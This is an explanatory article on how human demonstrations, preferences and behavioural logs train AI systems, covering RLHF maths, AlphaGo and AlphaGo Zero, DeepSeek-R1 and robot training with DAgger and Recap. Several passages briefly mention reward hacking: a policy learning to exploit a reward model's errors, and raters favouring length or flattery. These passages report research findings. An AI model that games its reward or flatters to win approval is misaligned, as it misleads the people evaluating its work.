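# Learning from human feedback and behaviour as a source of AI capability

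## How human judgements, demonstrations and recorded behaviour train a machine

Many artificial intelligence systems get part of their ability, and much of their manner, from people. Engineers collect records of what people did, chose or approved of, and a training procedure adjusts the system's policy until its output fits those records better. The policy is the part of the system that chooses an action, or the next word of a text, given the situation. The best-known such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached a wide public in late 2022 through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two independent papers from 2011.

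### One email, three kinds of data

Suppose a program drafts replies to a user's email. If the user writes a reply herself, her text is a demonstration, a record of a person doing the task, which the policy can copy. If the program shows her two drafts and she picks one, her choice is preference data, a record of which output a person judged better. If she sends one draft, rewrites another and deletes a third as she works, the program can keep a behavioural log, a record of what she did for her own purposes. Nobody asked her to rate the drafts, so any judgement in the log is implicit feedback, which the engineers have to infer.

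Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit yields all three signals: the edited text can serve as a demonstration, the user's change shows a preference for the edited version over the original, and the amount of editing is a cost, which is zero if the user sends the draft unchanged. In tests with a simulated user, combining the three signals worked better than relying on any one. An earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), reported that inferring preferences from edits reduced editing by 73 per cent in an email task and by 31 per cent in summarisation. Edits by real users are probably a noisier signal than simulated ones, because a person in a hurry may send a mediocre draft unchanged.

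### Copying what the person did

Imitation makes the person's action more probable. Roboticists call it behavioural cloning; people who train language models call it supervised fine-tuning. Training drives down a number called the loss, here minus the logarithm of a probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The situation is $x$, the person's action is $y^*$, and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The term $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the person's action. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

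Suppose the program has three possible replies to the colleague. It gives probability 0.60 to accepting, 0.10 to declining and 0.30 to proposing another time. The user proposes another time, so the loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. One training step (of size 1, on the raw scores behind the probabilities) changes the probabilities to 0.32, 0.09 and 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.53. A real reply is a string of words, so training repeats the calculation at each word, with many thousands of candidate words instead of three replies.

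Declining became slightly less probable in that step, although nobody had judged it a bad reply. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of what the person did lowers the probability of what they did not do. Kaufmann and colleagues note other limits of learning from demonstrations: it needs someone who can do the task well, the learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

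### Reinforcing what the policy did

Reinforcement learning starts from the policy's own actions. The program writes a draft, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring drafts more probable. The policy gradient states the rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, and the left-hand side is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it. On the right, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ means an average over actions that the policy itself produced. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction of parameter change that would make a given action more probable. The bracket $(r - b)$ is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward. Its size determines how far to move in that direction, and its sign determines whether to move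 forwards or backwards. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Training then takes a step whose size engineers call the learning rate. An early algorithm of this type is called REINFORCE, an acronym in which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds the same factors (step size, offset reward, and a term crediting the parameters behind the action).

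In the meeting example, the reward is 1 if the user sends a draft and 0 if she deletes it, and she sends only drafts that propose another time. The average reward, 0.30, is the baseline. If the program drafts an acceptance and she deletes it, one step of the same size as before lowers the probability of accepting from 0.60 to 0.55. The probability of proposing another time rises to 0.34, but that of declining also rises, to 0.11, because the deletion doesn't show which alternative was right. If the program happens to propose another time and she sends the draft, the probability of that reply rises from 0.30 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 after one step on the demonstration.

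Reinforcement is slower than copying here, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out an advantage: a policy that tries different actions can happen upon a strategy that appears in no demonstration, and the update will reinforce that strategy if it scores well. For example, a draft reply that offers two free slots from the calendar might please the user even though she has never written one like it.

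The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a test (a verifiable reward), or from a behavioural log. Choices between drafts usually reach the policy through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human judgement. The formula averages over the current policy's behaviour, so data from an older version fits it badly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists two practical problems with the plain method: each batch of responses is good for only one update, and a large update on a noisy estimate can destroy the model.

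Learning from reward and learning by imitation are mathematically similar. The policy gradient is the imitation gradient with each response weighted by its reward, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed that imitation can also be written as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and it is divided by the probability the policy gave to the match. If that probability is very low, the update is very large. They corrected this by scaling each update by the same probability, word by word. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 per cent to 18.0 with ordinary imitation and to 31.6 with the correction. The update rule, as well as the demonstrator, evidently affects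 how much a machine learns from a demonstration.

### What a base model already has

A language model begins this later training as a base model, which has already been trained extensively, but only to predict text. That first stage is also imitation, on a huge scale and with the same loss. Each next word of a web page or book is treated as the action its writer took.

Lambert illustrates the result by having the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model could already produce the fact before anyone supplied a demonstration or a preference, and later training changed what the model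 does with it.

This makes it hard to say what the later data adds. If a program drafts better emails after a month of feedback, the feedback may have taught it something new, or it may have made the program do more often what the base model could already do occasionally. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the second effect can be. The researchers made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", and changed nothing else. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42 to 78 per cent. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent, and that training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

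The cue works because of what the base model trained on. "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of its training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent without the edit. The synthetic examples further complicate the attribution, because by 2026 even a base model's training data is partly machine-written.

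### New ability, or old ability drawn out

In a given case, human data may have given the system a new ability, so that it can do something the version trained without the data could not do in any practical number of attempts. Or training may have drawn out and steered an ability that was already present, so that the system now does reliably what the earlier version did only occasionally or when given the right opening words.

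Under the strict test in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning has expanded an agent's capability if the trained agent solves at least one problem that its base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Allowing unlimited attempts is a problem because, as Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of texts. They therefore consider possibility in principle too weak a standard and ask instead what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. That seems right, but it means an ability is new only relative to a budget, so anyone claiming a new ability should state the budget.

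Whether reinforcement learning or imitation adds new behaviour also depends on the details of the training. Li and Liu show that with a strong KL penalty, which discourages departures from the base model, reinforcement learning mostly multiplies the probability of each existing response by a factor that grows with its reward. A response with zero probability therefore stays at zero. Imitation can introduce behaviour that the base model would rarely or never have produced, if the demonstrations contain it.

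Most of the measurements come from mathematics and other tasks that can be scored without a human judge. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

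*KARL* (2026), on training agents to find and use knowledge, is evidence for the other side. The trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. It also solved some questions of a kind that the researchers had removed from training because the base model never solved them. However, sixteen attempts is a fairly small number. On the 29 mathematics problems, the base model needed 64 to reach a success rate of 100 per cent.

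A better argument that reinforcement learning adds new ability comes from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which contends that it can strengthen simple steps until the model can chain them into solutions that the base model did not reach. In the synthetic experiments of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), mastery of the separate steps was not enough, and reward improved only those checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that already reached some correct solutions. Examples of how to combine the steps produced a few successes, and reward then built large gains on them. If this holds outside synthetic tasks, a handful of demonstrations could matter far more than their number suggests, because they produce the first successes for reward to reinforce. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when the basic skills are missing, adding them afterwards takes about as long as the original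 training.

How much data later training needs is a separate question from how much that training changes the model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the shortest program they could find that brings a model to a given score, counting any examples or altered parameters inside it. For some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. Base models could also reach strong scores, but the programs could take up megabytes or gigabytes, and later training cut their length by several orders of magnitude. Lambert likes the view that training after the base stage mainly draws out abilities the model already has, but now expects it to hold only for light training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 5 per cent as much computing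 time as the training of its base model, and that share has been growing across the field.

### What each kind of data costs

The three kinds of human data differ in price and in how far anyone can trust them.

| | Demonstration | Preference | Behavioural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | High: a capable person does the whole task | Lower: a person reads and picks | Near zero: the work happens anyway |
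| Volume | Small | Medium | Large, while people use the product |
| Main noise | The person's own errors and habits | Raters disagree, or favour length and flattery | Sending a draft may mean "good" or "no time" |
| Intent to teach | Usually | Yes | No |

Demonstrations and recorded behaviour can overlap. For example, a recorded game of Go can serve as a demonstration even though neither player meant to teach anyone.

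Preference data is still expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, delivered over about six weeks, with much of the early data wasted. Each comparison also provides little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model can learn to reward the wrong feature of the preferred output. According to Lambert, answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems, while leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

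People behave differently when they intend to teach a machine. An annotator makes choices to show what she prefers, whereas a user editing a drafted email is trying to fix it. Misra and colleagues count this in favour of edits, since the user has a stake in the result and doesn't need to be paid. But she may stop as soon as the draft is passable, so her edits may not show the best reply.

### The claim and the questions

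Some people conclude from methods like these that machines increasingly learn from people and share intelligence with them, rather than only serving them. On this view, a user who corrects a program's draft of her email gets the email written and also makes the program more capable, and the improved program then helps her do more. The claim is weaker if human data only improves a program's tone and style, and the exchange is one-sided if the people who supply the data get little back.

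Seven cases, from Go programs to chatbots in daily use, put it to the test, with the same questions for each:

- What did people supply, and did they mean to teach?
- How did engineers turn it into a training signal?
- What could the machine do that a version without the human data could not, and was that new ability or old ability drawn out?
- How did its behaviour change, for better or worse?
- What did the people get in return?

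## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: human games, then none

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules determine the winner, so a program can score its own games. Google's DeepMind laboratory built a Go program, AlphaGo, that began by copying human players. Within two years it had built another, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games. Comparing the two is probably the clearest test of what human examples contribute.

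### AlphaGo: copying people, then playing itself

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used behavioural cloning to train a policy on 30 million Go positions, each paired with the move that followed. These demonstrations came from games that people had played for their own sake on the KGS Go Server, an online Go service. In games it had not trained on, the policy predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another group.

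A copy of the policy then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The policy gradient adjusted it after each game. It won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original, which had learned only by imitating people. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. An earlier policy that had learned only by imitation had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

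AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions differ by one stone but share a single result. Its error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new games. Silver and colleagues replaced the human games with 30 million positions from self-play, each from a separate game, and the two errors became 0.226 and 0.234.

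During a match, AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves. The policy's probabilities steered the search towards promising moves, and the value network and fast simulated games evaluated the positions it reached. The policy that copied people guided this search better than the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

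AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero: copying its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs: a probability $p$ for each move and a forecast $v$ of the result, between −1 and 1. Its parameters start at random. Training then repeats a loop:

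1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, or that have a high $p$ but few visits, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.
2. The program converts the number of visits to each move into a probability, $\pi$. It draws its first 30 moves in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and afterwards plays the most visited move.
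3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training moves $p$ towards $\pi$ and $v$ towards $z$.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new checkpoint plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it replaces that network and generates the next games.

The loss in step 4 is:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

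The first term penalises wrong forecasts and the last discourages very large parameters. The middle term is the imitation loss from the previous section, with the search's probabilities in place of a person's move. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60 and move B 0.10, but the search visits A 300 times and B 1,100 times. The targets are then 0.19 for A and 0.69 for B.

AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and it improves as the network improves, whereas a fixed collection of human games cannot.

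People still supplied the rules, the scoring, the symmetries of the board and a network design from image recognition. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. It had found many standard corner sequences on its own and came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn, only late in training. The network started with random parameters, so training created all of this ability rather than drawing out ability it already had.

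### Better at predicting people, worse at Go

The 100–0 score overstates the effect of removing human data, because the two programs also had different designs. Silver and colleagues found that using a newer type of network added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

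They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero's own network design on human games from KGS, with the same loss except for a lower weight on forecasting the result. This network was stronger at first. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, although it remained worse at predicting what people would do. The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught one. The self-taught network was better at predicting who won the professional games, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (The text of the manuscript has this the other way round, but these are the figures in its table of results.)

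A network can predict human moves better than another network and still play worse, because the imitation loss rewards matching what people do, including their mistakes. Suppose that in some position 60 per cent of players choose a natural-looking move that loses, and the other 40 per cent choose the move that wins. A perfect imitator gives the losing move a probability of 0.6. If it plays its most probable move, it matches the players' choice 60 per cent of the time but loses the game. A policy trained to win plays the winning move, which matches the players' choice only 40 per cent of the time.

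The comparison has weaknesses. The KGS games were between amateurs, so professional games might have produced a stronger imitator. Self-play also generated far more data, since 4.9 million games of about 150 moves each contain over 700 million positions.

Silver and colleagues suggest that human data may limit how good a system trained to reproduce it can become, because training it only to match its demonstrators does nothing to improve it once it matches them. In practice, such a system can play slightly better than a typical demonstrator, because always choosing the most common move filters out individual mistakes. But it cannot learn that a move nobody plays is good.

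This argument applies only when a program is trained solely by imitation and nothing else helps choose its moves. AlphaGo's policy learned to copy amateurs, but with search and a value network added, the program beat a professional. AlphaGo Master, which started with human games and continued with self-play, beat leading professionals 60–0 online.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games may have left Master with a lasting handicap, but Master also used hand-designed features and simulated games that AlphaGo Zero did not use, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data. The KGS players whose games were used to train the early versions got nothing directly in return, though Go players have since learned from the programs' moves.

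### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no worked solutions, but a great deal of human text

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar experiment with language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human ways of reasoning might restrict what a model could discover. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using verifiable rewards and no worked solutions. A program checked the final answer against the known one, or tested the model's code. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

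For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The number $A_i$ replaces "reward minus baseline" in the policy gradient. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If none is right, all the rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this shortage of reward is especially severe when the domain or style of reasoning is new to the model.

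Even when both players in a game of Go move at random, one of them wins, so self-play provides a signal from the first game. A language model that produced random words would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have almost no signal to learn from. This is probably the main reason AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, while R1-Zero had to start from a pretrained model.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this data with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. They also found that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Despite its name, R1-Zero has more in common with the original AlphaGo than with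 AlphaGo Zero, because the original AlphaGo also learned to imitate people before it was trained by reinforcement learning to win.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Both of the higher figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

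But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at general questions, which its training had not covered.

### What curated examples repaired

To build DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues returned to the same base model and first trained it to imitate several thousand curated examples of reasoning in a conversational, more human style. They then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. A second round of imitation used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These samples combined the model's own best answers with material on other subjects. A last round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

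| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the curated examples | R1 after reasoning rewards | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

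The curated examples greatly improved how well the model followed instructions and how much judges liked its answers. Its AIME score after this training was far below R1-Zero's, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Still, a few thousand examples had produced a large gain before the model received any reward, since the base model scored 15.6 per cent when R1-Zero's training began. Much of that gain may have come from drawing out ability the base model already had, as happened when the single word "Okay" nearly doubled another base model's score.

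Reinforcement learning then restored the AIME score, but the final R1 remained below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. This is some evidence that human-style examples can limit a model's performance, but it is not conclusive because the two models differed in several other ways. One difference was the language reward, which slightly lowered performance in separate tests. Guo and colleagues kept it because people find the results easier to read.

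### Did the reward add ability?

The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that training gave the model new ability or that it drew out ability the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in other models using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

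A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two such problems, and training raises the success rate on one to 60 per cent and lowers it on the other to zero. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 1 to 30 per cent, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

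Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

| | First attempt | At least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The starting model had solved all but one of those 20.

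Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Imitation did better on this measure. A model of similar size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts they were given. Self-play had overtaken imitation in Go, where the demonstrators were people whom the program could surpass. Here a small model had a lot to gain from imitation because it was copying a much stronger model.

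Yue and colleagues also point to the enormous number of possible texts. A response that departs far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and receives no reward, so training mostly reinforces the kinds of answer the model already gives. AlphaGo Zero had a search that found better moves for it to copy, whereas these models learned only from their own attempts.

It is less clear that the result applies to R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. Their 450-step run used roughly 460,000 responses, while R1-Zero's used about 5.3 million, many of them much longer. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems when given many attempts at each, but still fewer than the base model. They leave open whether much longer training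 would close the gap.

Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The results of the KARL search agents, described earlier, are also evidence against a strict limit.

Yue and colleagues make a good case that short training runs on small models mostly draw out abilities the models already have, but they don't make a good case that reward can do nothing more. The practical gain is large either way, since few users would read through 256 answers to find the right one. Even if R1-Zero did acquire new abilities, it could do so only because training on human text had already made some of its attempts succeed.

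### When a machine cannot check its own success

In Go, learning from human games saved less than a day of training, because the program could score every game and even random play produced wins. Human examples limit a program's ability when it learns only by imitation and the demonstrators are no better than people. In mathematics, a program can check answers, but a model starting from nothing would almost never find a correct one, so the human text used to train the base model was necessary, though worked solutions were not.

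Many tasks have no reliable check. Nobody can write a rule that decides whether an essay is good, and when a reward model replaces the rule, the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors. Guo and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of their method. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

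Even so, they used a language model in place of human raters for some judgements. To train the reward model for helpfulness, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times for each pair, and kept 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 had itself learned from human text and further training, however.

Researchers are also trying to extend automatic rewards to subjects where answers are hard to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes using the model's own probabilities to judge how well an answer agrees with a reference answer, which allows partial credit. But this still requires a good reference answer. In tasks such as drafting an email, a good answer depends on what the sender wants to say, so the reference has to come from the sender or from someone who can judge on her behalf.

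## Robots taught by demonstration and correction

Folding a shirt is another task that is hard to check automatically, so engineers still rely on people to judge a robot's results as well as to show it the task. In November 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence announced π∗0.6, a robot policy trained on demonstrations by people who guided the arms remotely, on corrections they made during the robot's own attempts, and on the robot's successes and failures. The company's newer model, π0.7, released in April 2026, learned partly from data that π∗0.6 had produced.

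### Why copying fails over long tasks

Suppose a robot trained by behavioural cloning makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. An error would matter less if the robot always recovered immediately, since it would then average only one wrong step in 100.

A policy cloned from demonstrations has learned only from situations that its demonstrators reached. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains that a missed grasp or a knocked-over object puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. In the worst case, the robot never recovers, and every step after the first error is also wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being the first error, doubling the task from 50 steps to 100 then more than triples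 the average number of wrong steps, from 11 to 37.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved a general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Let $J$ be the expected cost of a whole task, with each step costing at most 1. If a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert $\pi_E$ visits, then over $T$ steps:

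$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Their own method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has a bound that grows only linearly:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any policy of the chosen type can achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds of training, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. The most that one wrong step can add to the cost, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, is $u$. The bound assumes enough rounds of training and an expert who can give the right action wherever the learner ends up. It is also useful only if the robot's mistakes can be corrected. If the robot smashes the cup, even an expert cannot save the attempt, so $u$ may be nearly as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic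 in $T$ again.

DAgger achieves this by asking people about the situations that the learner itself reaches. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the loop:

1. A mixture of the expert and the current policy performs the task.
2. The expert labels each situation reached with the action she would have taken.
3. Engineers add these labels to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. They train a new policy on the whole collection and start again.

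Ross and his co-authors tested the method on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The method outperformed earlier ones in both games.

Labelling is harder for a robot arm that receives 50 commands a second, because nobody can say afterwards what each joint should have done at each moment. Roboticists therefore often use a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. The person provides labels only while in control, so the linear bound does not automatically apply.

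### From a person at the controls to a training signal

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called Recap. The robot used in the paper has three cameras and two arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper. During a demonstration, an operator guides the arms remotely while the system records the camera images, the joint and gripper positions, and the movements the operator commands. At 50 commands a second, making an espresso in 200 seconds takes 10,000 commands, which the trained policy produces in short batches.

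The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It combines Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, with a smaller network that produces the movements. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations of many tasks by many robots, then on demonstrations of the task they wanted it to perform.

The robot then practised, making some attempts alone. During others, an operator watched and took over when it made a mistake. These corrections became demonstrations that started from situations the robot's own actions had led to. People also judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

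That verdict covers the whole attempt, which may include thousands of good and bad movements. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled filter that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to insert it. To find the movement responsible, the researchers trained a value function, a separate model that estimates from the camera images how many steps remain before success. Every step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The score for a movement, called its advantage, compares the estimates before and after it:

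$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

The rewards $r_k$ are the costs of the next 50 steps, which last one second. $V(o_t)$ is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, given the observation $o_t$. Suppose the estimate is 3,000 steps, and one second later it is 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it fumbles and the estimate rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. (The researchers rescale the values to between −1 and 0, which does not affect the principle.)

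The advantage then becomes a text label. In most tasks, roughly the best 40 per cent of the practice data gets "Advantage: positive" and the rest gets "Advantage: negative". For folding T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, only about the best 10 per cent gets the positive label.

Amin and colleagues treat every correction as positive, whatever its score, so a poor correction also goes into the training data as an example to follow. They justify the rule by assuming that experts always correct well, but they concede that even experts cannot intervene with consistent quality.

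The policy learns from all the movements, good and bad, by minimising:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell) - \alpha\log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, \ell)$$

This formula uses the earlier imitation loss twice. The movement is $a$, the observation is $o$, the instruction is $\ell$ and the label is $I$, while $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. In practice, the researchers simply hide the label in 30 per cent of the examples, and they approximate the loss for continuous movements. After training, they always give the policy the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that scored well. They can also amplify the label's effect, but amplifying it too much makes the robot move too aggressively.

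Where AlphaGo Zero imitated its own search, π∗0.6 imitates the better parts of its own attempts and the people who rescued the others.

For each further round, the researchers collect more attempts and retrain both models on all the data for the task. They start each retraining from the models trained on many tasks, to prevent drift over several rounds.

### What practice added to demonstrations

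Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). The changes in the table are relative to the policy that had learned from demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised it.

| Task | What counted as success | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
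| Varied laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Double espresso | Every step within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Box assembly | A flat sheet turned into a labelled, stacked box within 600 seconds | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

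The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that practice helps, because nobody corrected the robot. People only judged and reset its attempts, and its throughput rose by half. In the other tasks, the robot learned from both corrections and unaided attempts. No comparison left out only the corrections, so their separate contribution is unknown.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether a further test also isolated practice. The robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The appendix also calls the 600 unaided box attempts "demonstrations". Until the researchers resolve the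 contradiction, the 97 per cent success rate is good evidence for Recap as a whole but not for practice alone.

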